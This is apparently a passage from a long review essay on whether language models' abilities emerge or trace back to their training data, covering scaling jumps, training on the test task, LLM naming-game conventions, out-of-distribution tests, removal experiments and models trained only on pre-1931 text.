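| An ability is emergent if | What an outsider would need |
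|---|---|
| nothing in the training data taught it | the training data, and a way to trace abilities to it |
| the data taught it, but the developers didn't know | a record of what the developers knew |
| the model learned it from its pretraining data | tests of the model before post-training |
| larger models have it and smaller ones don't | tests of models of different sizes |
| it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | tests of models of many sizes |

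Only the strict version of "not trained for it" requires access to the training data. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that proving it for a commercial model with undisclosed data is "out of the question". They add that nobody had proved it for an open-data model either, because there was no method for tracing an answer to the material behind it. Spiesberger and colleagues later searched Olmo 3's data by meaning, which is a partial method of this kind. Rogers and Luccioni do not consider newly written tests sufficient, because a new question may closely resemble an old one. They cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with a language model's data.

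Their standard requires that the training data contain no evidence the model could have based its answers on. No learner could meet this standard if it is read broadly. A narrower claim, that the training included no practice on the task itself, could at least be true, and it is the one that matters to someone who wants to know whether a model's skill extends beyond what its developer prepared it for.

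In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) write that claims of emergent abilities assume the ability is new and general, does not depend on memorized data or shortcuts, is absent in simpler models, and is unexpected given the training data and the model's size. They say that none of these assumptions "has been conclusively verified".

They would call a language model's ability emergent only if researchers found a few simple quantities inside the model that predict its behavior, much as engineers can predict how a fluid will flow from quantities such as pressure, without tracking its molecules. Researchers need the weights more than the training data to look for such quantities, so outsiders could study DeepSeek's models in this way but not GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would still need to know something about the training to judge whether the ability was surprising.

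### Sudden improvement with scale

In the best-known claim about scale, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. In one example from Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights solved 1% of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the scoring rule. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a sum has three digits and each is equally hard, these scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Accuracy per digit therefore climbs fairly steadily, given that the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one.

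According to Rogers and Luccioni, Wei replied that people care about whole answers. That is a good reason to report the score, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happened in the model. Rogers and Luccioni add that researchers have usually tested too few model sizes to know whether a rise is sharp. A jump with scale also doesn't show that a model gained an ability without being trained for it. If models of every size have trained on material similar to the test, the larger ones will still do better because they can learn more from it.

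### Practice on the test's task type

*Training on the test task* means training a model with knowledge of the type of task an evaluation uses, but not on the evaluation's own items. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data because major benchmarks use that format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and measure how much it distorts comparisons between models.

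The study tested 56 base models, which have only been through pretraining, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. It compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because around that time developers began to mention practices that shape training data with tests in mind. Alibaba included instructions with answers in the pretraining data of its Qwen models, and Meta used benchmark results to help choose Llama 3's mixture of data.

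Newer models might also do better simply because their developers used more computing power. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this equation:

score = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in pretraining and *r* is the score from random guessing. Extra computing power makes no difference up to a threshold, *c*. Beyond it, the score rises by a fixed amount, set by *α*, each time computing power doubles. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

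That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then finetuned all the models on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the lead had fallen to about half a point on both tests, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the finetuning than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

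The researchers also created the lead themselves by finetuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared when the researchers finetuned both groups further.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked test questions produced the newer models' lead. MMLU questions list four lettered answers, and the model has to give a letter. For two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally check which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three tests both ways.

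| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, most probable continuation | Newer models' lead, lettered answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not significant | 7 points |
| ARC | not significant | 12 points |
| HellaSwag | not significant | 11 points |

The questions were the same, so a model that had memorized their content should have benefited in both formats. A leaked copy of MMLU with its answer letters might help only in the lettered format, but that wouldn't explain HellaSwag well, because evaluators don't usually present it with lettered answers. Apparently the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know more. Finetuning on the MMLU practice questions also removed their lead on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice material only had to match the test's format.

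The newer models' skill may still be real, because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics. The study doesn't test how far that knowledge extends. Its claim about the newer models' training is an inference from how they respond to finetuning, since most of their developers did not publish the data. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures can't be applied to 2026 models.

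### What practice does to the jump

On MMLU, the older models scored close to random guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then improved quickly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the scale at which this improvement began after different amounts of practice. The last column shows how much of the variation in scores a steady rise with computing power would explain. Computing power is measured in arithmetic operations.

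| Practice examples | Computing power at which scores begin to rise | Variation explained by a steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 examples, the improvement began at less than a twentieth of the original computing power, and most of the apparent jump disappeared. A model with 410 million weights could do what had previously required about 7 billion, so much of the apparent effect of size had depended on the models' lack of practice. Schaeffer's point about scoring does not explain this case, because the jump on MMLU remained when the researchers used a smoother score based on the probabilities models assigned to the answers.

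Suppose a company's new model does well on a type of problem that its predecessor could not handle. It may have improved because it is larger or because the company added practice problems of that type, and outsiders usually know neither the size nor the training mix. Searching for leaked test items would not show which explanation is right, since practice can raise scores even when no test items have leaked, as in the experiment with murder mysteries.

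If every model is given the same practice on a task, nobody needs to know how much practice each had before. The method can therefore be used when training data is undisclosed, as it was for most of the 56 models. But it requires finetuning, so outsiders can't use it on a model such as GPT-6 Astra without the company's permission. If two models perform equally well after the same practice, neither was better at learning the task, but this doesn't establish how either model solves it.

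### The naming game

The dispute over emergence in groups of models began with *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The researchers created groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, and had randomly chosen pairs play a game in which each player picked one of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers prompted each agent to maximize its own points and showed it its last five rounds, but did not mention that it belonged to a group. They also shuffled the list of letters for every player in every round.

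In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2025, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and groups of each of three Llama models all reached internal agreement on a letter, though the letter differed between groups.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players benefit from making the same choice, and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that all the players would converge on one choice. GPT-4.1 gave all three answers in the published example, though it did not identify the game as the naming game.

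They also objected that the simulation code makes agents drop all their words except the matching one after a match, which makes further matches more likely. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend this rule in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* as a standard part of the naming game. They add that the rule only helps a pair to agree, and that the harder question is how pairs that have agreed on different names reach a common one.

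The two sides also mean different things by "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it when interactions between pairs lead a whole group to coordinate without central direction. A group could do that even if every member had learned how to coordinate from books. Barrie and Törnberg treat it as a claim about where the agents' behavior came from.

### Whether recognizing the game explains the convention

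Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population. The models always answered that it was one person. For a two-player game, models advise repeating whatever worked. That advice would not lead a group to agree, because different pairs would settle on different names.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, supports this point. Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. If agents always did this, a Q player and an M player who met would swap letters, and two players who matched would keep theirs. A group that began with 12 of each would therefore stay that way, so agreement has to come from how agents respond to longer histories.

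Llama 3.1 favored M over Q in those longer histories. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this made M the more common convention, although individual agents had no initial preference.

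Even if the models recalled that coordination games converge, that would not explain why M won, because nothing in the published research on such games favors M over Q. The abstract of Barrie and Törnberg's paper says that the results are "better explained by data leakage" and that the models reproduce conventions from their training. This is a stronger claim than the title's, which is only that emergence and data leakage predict the same observations. If they do, those observations cannot favor either explanation.

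Training probably does explain the choice of letter, but through the preferences of individual agents. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual agents strongly preferred it. Such preferences presumably come from patterns in the training data. Flint, Aiello and colleagues later found, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), that interaction can strengthen these preferences, override them or create new ones.

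*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a further result from Flint Ashery and colleagues that weakens part of the reply. The researchers had argued that the outcome varies between runs, but this holds only for small enough groups. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words, though for large groups the researchers simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from the models. Anagnou and Salge also note that the groups' convergence is not surprising, because the experimenters had rewarded matching.

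Other evidence in the reply is more persuasive. A few agents that always played a different letter could overturn an established convention, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one without that pressure. A model that was just acting out a story about convergence should have kept the convention. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which put different models in the same group, the group adopted the stronger model's convention. Knowing that such games converge would not explain why a weaker model adopted a stronger one's choice.

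In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested the naming game on models with downloadable weights. At first the agents seemed to agree through a shared preference among the names rather than by negotiating. When Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order, seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so a shared preference for a position in the list cannot explain their result.

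### When recognition does change behavior

Barrie and Törnberg's worry is better founded for other experiments, such as the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject low offers. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided the game because most models, when asked, answered that they based their choices on published research.

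Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned 40 of the 100 points. A player who follows the payoffs should reject any offer below 40, but only one of twelve models did. Another started rejecting low offers after the change, but used the threshold people usually use instead of 40. Changing the payoffs distinguishes calculation from imitation without access to the training data, though a model may also miss the right threshold because it misunderstands the new rule.

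*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal (2026)* repeated a classic conformity experiment in which a participant hears everyone else give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went along with the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it was unnamed. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. Recognizing an experiment can therefore change what a model does, but a model that can describe an experiment when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg's interviews measure only whether a model has the knowledge.

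According to *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)*, newer models recognize social experiments more often, so evaluators will need such controls more. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but consider the problem "fundamental and intractable" without strict control over the training data. They acknowledge a similar problem with humans, as economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in coordination games. Researchers can still study these students by varying the game.

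### In-context learning as a middle position

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that models extrapolate from their training data, and that the prompt determines which parts of that data they use. They reject both the view that models merely repeat likely text and the view that models have developed advanced reasoning.

People who claim that abilities emerge mainly cite *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can infer that it must add one to each sum and answer 12. It is not just repeating the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text, which is surely 11.

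In-context learning still depends on training. Models can continue patterns of random tokens, but one study cited by Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues found that they do this less well when the tokens are rare in the pretraining data. Another, which ran about 1,000 experiments, found that base models could not solve benchmark tasks without examples. With examples, they could solve mostly the same tasks that models trained to follow instructions could solve without any. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues infer that both kinds of model use the same mechanism, which grows stronger with scale and may produce apparent jumps when it becomes strong enough for a task. The overlap fits this explanation, but models using different mechanisms could also solve the same easy tasks.

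Critics also cite failures on altered problems. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking colored blocks, GPT-4 solved about 36% of the problems. When researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, it solved none without an example and 2% with one. The critics argue that the new words no longer led the model to the relevant training material.

Such failures are weaker evidence now that the best models can handle scrambled alphabets and unpublished physics problems. Extrapolation could still explain both successes, but only if models can extrapolate much further than the 2025 examples suggest.

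Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues set two conditions for evidence of more advanced reasoning. Evaluators must show that recall is not the likely explanation, given what was in the training data. They must also show that the prompt did not reduce the task to comparing new items with the examples provided. Hidden data makes the first condition harder to meet, though new or altered problems can help. It is unclear when the second is met, because every prompt gives some guidance, and a defender of their account could attribute any success to that guidance.

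To be testable, the account must therefore specify how far extrapolation can go. One of its own examples suggests how. It contrasts a student who learns to recognize verbs with a linguist who works out the parts of speech of an unfamiliar language, and it places models at the student's level. Evaluators could invent a language after a model's release, give the model sentences with translations but no grammatical analysis, and ask it to identify the word classes and justify them. If the language were unlike those in linguistics textbooks, success would count against the account. A defender could still say that the model drew on descriptions of other languages, but the linguist draws on them too.

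## Generalization beyond the training data, tested where the data is known

To measure how far a model can extrapolate beyond its training data, researchers have to know what that data contains. They know this when they train the model themselves or when the data is public. They can then count how often something occurs in the data, or remove it and test whether a model trained without it can still handle it.

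### What "out of distribution" means

Training data can be treated as a sample from a probability distribution, *P*, which gives the probability of each possible input. The items of a test come from a distribution too, *T*. If *T* is the same as *P*, the items may be new to the model but they are of a familiar kind. *Out-of-distribution generalization* is success on inputs from a *T* that differs from *P* in a stated way, for instance because the problems are longer or the pictures are drawings instead of photographs. The cost of the change is

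loss = (accuracy on new items from *P*) − (accuracy on items from *T*).

A model that generalizes well loses little.

Fodor describes an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on logic problems generated by a program. BERT solved nearly all new problems from the same program. The researchers then used a slightly different program to generate problems from the same range, and BERT's accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance, although people could see no overall difference between the two sets. BERT had been relying on statistical quirks in the first program's output. Because the researchers controlled both programs, they knew exactly what had changed. Fodor concludes that learning from statistics has inherent limits, but one small model is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

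With a closed-data model, outsiders do not know *P*, so they cannot measure the first accuracy in the formula or say how *T* differs from the training data. The same test may be out of distribution for one model and not for another. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains drawings of the kinds of objects that appear in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 0.04% of these drawings in ImageNet's training photographs and of 3.1% in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They add that researchers rarely check whether a test labeled "out-of-distribution" is actually out of distribution for the model being tested.

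A company's claim that its model generalizes out of distribution has no definite meaning until the company describes the training distribution. Testing the model on new problems doesn't remove the need for that description. This year's AIME problems, for example, come from much the same distribution as last year's.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds the training history into the definition of intelligence. A high level of skill at a known task proves little, Chollet argues, because developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data or by building in knowledge of the task. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

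skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the information a system has about a task before it starts to learn, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* measures how much the test situations differ from those the system has encountered.

Suppose two models each solve 80% of a new type of puzzle, one after 100 practice puzzles and the other after 100,000. If they started with the same negligible priors and the test was equally hard for both, the first model would score about a thousand times higher on Chollet's measure. An outsider who sees only the 80% scores cannot rank the models on that measure. Of its four quantities (skill, priors, experience and generalization difficulty), outsiders can observe only skill when a model's training data is closed, since generalization difficulty also depends on what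 the model has already seen.

The measure would be hard to compute even if the data were published. Chollet's formal version uses the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general procedure can find that length. It is also unclear whether a language model's pretraining should count as priors or as experience when the task is new. Chollet's own ARC-AGI puzzles avoid some of these problems by requiring only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This limits how much acquired knowledge helps, but a developer can still give a model practice puzzles, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5.

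*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The dispute over closed-data models doesn't depend on settling this, because either way we need to know how much practice a model has had to tell whether its score reflects that practice or an ability to learn.

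### Common numbers and rare ones

The simplest way to use a searchable corpus is to count how often something occurs in it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on arithmetic, including conversions between units of time. Its training data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. For the conversions, they counted how often the number occurred near the unit of time. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of the numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth, using prompts with eight worked examples.

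| Task | Average accuracy | Gap between common and rare, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Converting years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Converting decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

GPT-J was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, though someone who has learned to multiply would find the two about equally hard. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training data. Razeghi and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot interpret any score of this kind without information about the training data, and should claim reasoning only after showing that frequency makes no difference.

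They do not claim that frequency caused the gap. Some numbers, such as 10 and 20, are both common in text and easy to multiply by, which would produce part of the gap in any learner that makes mistakes. The gap also does not necessarily mean that the model recalled particular calculations. It might have learned an unreliable method that works better with numbers that appeared often in its training data.

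Converting decades to years is the exception that helps most in interpreting the other results. The task requires only adding a zero, yet with two examples in the prompt the gap between common and rare numbers was still 39 points. With eight examples, the gap disappeared. GPT-J had apparently learned the rule and could apply it to both, though Razeghi and colleagues allow that they may have counted the wrong thing. The same model could thus depend heavily on frequency in one task and hardly at all in another. The method also can't reveal such dependence in a model that solves every problem, because that model shows no gap however it gets its answers. Razeghi and colleagues say that a gap of zero would not be enough to establish reasoning.

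### Removing the look-alikes

Counting can only show a correlation, but removing material and retraining the model shows what that material contributed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this with CLIP, an image model that learns from pictures and their captions and classifies new pictures by choosing the best-fitting caption. CLIP was known for recognizing drawings far better than models trained on ImageNet, and the researchers suspected that this was only because its training data from the web included similar drawings.

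CLIP correctly classified 69% of the test drawings that had a near-duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with no close match, which gave some reason to think that its accuracy depended on similar training images. For each test drawing, the researchers then found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every web image from CLIP's training data that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the training data no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet is.

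When CLIP was trained from scratch without the look-alikes, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet that do equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so the look-alikes accounted for roughly 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead. The same procedure lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and changed it by less than half a point on four other test sets.

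Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the training images most similar to the test images. Deleting the sketches that most resemble a test sketch of a dog leaves plenty of sketches of cats, and CLIP may have combined these with photographs of dogs. A stricter experiment would remove all drawings, but the researchers could not reliably decide what counts as one (a tattoo, for example, or a doodle on a mug in a photograph), so they do not claim to have measured out-of-distribution performance. They do refute the more specific suspicion that CLIP's success came mainly from close matches, which critics most often raise about language models.

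### Removing a construction from English

A whole category is easier to remove when it is a grammatical pattern. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" does not normally go with a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this pattern without any examples of it. They used a corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might plausibly encounter while growing up. A search program found 2,448 examples of the pattern, in 0.02% of the utterances. Misra and Mahowald trained some small models on the full corpus and others on a version that replaced these examples with other text to keep the length the same.

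The test contained 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. A model got an item right if it assigned the correct phrase a higher probability, adjusted for word frequency, than each of four faulty versions. One version had the adjective and number in the wrong order, and the other three each lacked the article, the adjective or the number. Random guessing on each comparison would get (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of items right.

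Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, while those trained without any examples of the pattern scored 47%. Programs that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero, so the result does not come from familiar strings of words.

The search may have missed some examples. In a final check it had found 17 of 18, which suggests that about 140 remained. Misra and Mahowald assumed 300 remained and tested how much a model could learn from that many. They put 300 phrases with an ungrammatical word order into the corpus in place of real examples, and their conclusions did not change. Models also learned ungrammatical orders less well when those orders replaced all 2,448 examples. One group of models trained on phrases like "ninety whopping a pages" scored 37% on that order and about 43% on the grammatical order, which was not in its training data.

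The models had learned the pattern from related patterns, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single unit. When the researchers removed sentences like this too, the models rated the unseen pattern as 36.5% less probable on average, while removing a similar amount of other text had little effect. Seeing the pattern with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns also helped the models more than seeing a few combinations repeatedly.

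The models generalized, even though their training data contained similar material. Because the data is known, we can say fairly precisely how that material differed from the test. It used a related construction, with other words in another order. Nobody could give such a description for Llama 2, which scored 83% on the same test after training on undisclosed text.

### Models that have read nothing recent

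A date is a convenient boundary between a model's training data and the scientific ideas it is tested on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving such a model the observations available at the time and checking whether it invents similar principles. Success would be informative only if the training data contained no later material, and failure would tell us little if the model was not otherwise capable.

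An ordinary model's training data includes histories of science, so it can answer questions about past theories from memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48% when every name was disguised, about the same as guessing (50%). It still recognized relativity every time, because the formula identifies the theory. Lost recall is not the only possible explanation for the drop, because accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two cases out of five that were invented for the study and so appear in no history book. Meaningful names seem to help the model reason about a case as well as recall it.

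Training a new model on old text avoids the need for disguises. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several such projects, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report the most direct test of a later idea in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, six decades before the programming language Python existed. They gave models of this kind a few example Python programs and then exercises from a standard test, with 100 attempts at each.

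The models solved some, but all the correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example with small random changes would also sometimes produce the right answer within 100 attempts, so the number of successful attempts matters. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, and the historical models improved slowly but steadily as they grew.

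*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares historical and modern models on multiple-choice tests, including ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Guessing gives about 25% on each test.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
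| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Luo and colleagues see signs of reasoning in their model, TypewriterLM, because it matches GPT-2 XL on the hard science questions. Both models score barely above chance on those, so the easy questions are better evidence. TypewriterLM got 43% of them right, and it cannot have read the benchmark, which was published a century after the cutoff for its training data, unless the filtering failed badly.

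The researchers also rewrote part of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, in 1800s prose, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. The rewritten questions were meant to be as hard as the originals, and a general change in difficulty cannot explain the result because the two scores moved in opposite directions. Benchmark scores therefore depend partly on how closely the benchmark's style matches the training data, and outsiders cannot tell how large this effect is for a model whose training data is closed.

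Keeping later text out of training data is difficult even for people who choose every source. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II. TypewriterLM had picked up the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library catalog dated some journals by their first issue. Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by asking about 1,168 events after 1913, and at most 0.1% of the answers were fully correct. But the same version of the model got only 6.2% fully correct for events before 1913, so the test would reveal few of any leaks in its training data. A common alternative is to measure whether a model assigns lower probability to accounts of later years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tried this on a model of classical Chinese, found that the probability also fell after 1840 in models of older text whose training data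 did not end in 1840.

A model pretrained on old text can also pick up modern influences in later training. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version spoke in listicles afterward. TypewriterLM's developers limited its training answers to words from the old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

These leaks are a poor explanation for the Python results, since facts about the United Nations don't help a model write programs. They matter much more for the Einstein test, where one misdated physics journal could contain the answer. The historical models are also weak for reasons unrelated to their cutoff dates. Scans of old books contain so many errors that, in Levine and colleagues' experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from text transcribed by people. If talkie failed to invent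 relativity, that would therefore be weak evidence about what a stronger model could do.

### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, controlled a different property of the data. They started from a result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. If 40 of 100 birds in a sample belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 40%. In the same way, the share of facts that occur exactly once in a training set, *m*, estimates how much true material the set has missed. Earlier theorists had used *m* to explain why models make things up. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that discoveries come from the same unexplored territory, and derive a limit on the probability that a model's output is a discovery:

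probability of a discovery ≤ *β*(*m* + *c* + *e*).

Here *c* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and *e* is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the training set grows. Each plausible but unseen statement has some probability of being true given the training data, and *β* is the highest of these probabilities. If *β* is one half, the model produces on average at most one discovery for each plausible falsehood.

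To test the idea, they trained models on datasets with different values of *m*. In one task the model proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and in the other it proposed changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that became known after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on datasets with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries in both fields, and this held for two families of models. Greater variety in the training data did not explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

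The experiment used pretrained models with downloadable weights, and the researchers did not control the pretraining. But every version of a model had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain why one version made more discoveries than another. Comparisons like this can show what added data does to a model whose earlier data is unknown, though they do not reveal where its existing abilities came from.

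### From small open models to large closed ones

Like frontier models, Misra and Mahowald's models were transformers, the standard design for language models, and learned by predicting the next token. They learned a pattern that was absent from their data, which disproves the general claim that such systems can only return what they have read. There is no obvious reason why the additional weights and training text of frontier models should remove that ability, and talkie's slow progress with Python suggests that it grows with size.

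The case against is mostly about scale and post-training. GPT-6 Astra's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the size of Misra and Mahowald's corpus. Bordt and colleagues found that larger models also gain more from each copy of a test item, so a frontier model has more text to recall and is better at recalling it. Its developers also add reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems, which none of the grammar models received. Finally, judging whether a phrase is good English is a very different task from proving a theorem.

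We can't assume that a frontier model succeeds in the same way the grammar models did, and the same caution applies to the critics' evidence. Razeghi and colleagues studied a model that got most multiplications wrong, and BERT is older and smaller still. The weaknesses of these models may not persist in models that solve unpublished physics problems.

Controlled studies show that models can generalize well beyond what word-matching would allow. This makes it more believable that a closed-data model generalized in a particular case, but doesn't prove it. To prove it, the developer would have to run a removal experiment on its own model, retraining it without the relevant data. Retraining a frontier model for every disputed ability would be prohibitively expensive, but a developer could run the experiment on a smaller model trained on the same mixture of data and publish the result without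 publishing the data.

Open data would not bring certainty either. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, they searched only 1% of the pretraining text. If an equivalent of a test item occurs *k* times in the whole, a random 1% sample contains at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of finding a copy is about 4% if there are four copies, which was enough to raise scores noticeably in Bordt and colleagues' experiments. It reaches 99% only if there are about 460. A complete search would find only the copies that its method can recognize. Misra and Mahowald's program missed one example in 18 of a pattern with a fixed word order, and a mathematical idea has no fixed word order. They took a practical approach, estimating how much the search had missed, assuming the true amount was about twice that, and checking whether so small a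 remainder could account for the result.

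## New proofs and discoveries as evidence

When a model solves an open problem, readers can tell that the answer was new without searching the training data. Nobody had solved the problem before, so no web page, textbook or set of practice problems could contain the solution, and the model cannot have recalled it. TheoPhysEval used unpublished calculations that an expert could finish in about a day, whereas specialists have worked on some open problems for decades without solving them.

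When an AI system solves a problem that people list as open, it is hard to know whether someone had already solved it. The solution may have been widely known, and whoever made the list missed it. It may have existed somewhere obscure, such as a forgotten paper, a doctoral thesis or a private draft. Or there may have been no solution, only the theorems and techniques from which someone could build one.

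When a model solves a famous problem, critics can hardly argue that the solution was already widely known, because specialists would have heard of it. They can more plausibly argue that it was obscure, since the model's training data may include papers that no living specialist remembers. If only the results needed for the proof existed, the model had to combine them, as mathematicians do, and recall alone does not explain the solution. Critics can still question how large the remaining step was, since a theorem that follows in three lines from a 1990 paper is weak evidence of reasoning. They can judge the size of that step by reading the earlier paper, which does not require access to the training data.

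### Erdős problems that already had solutions

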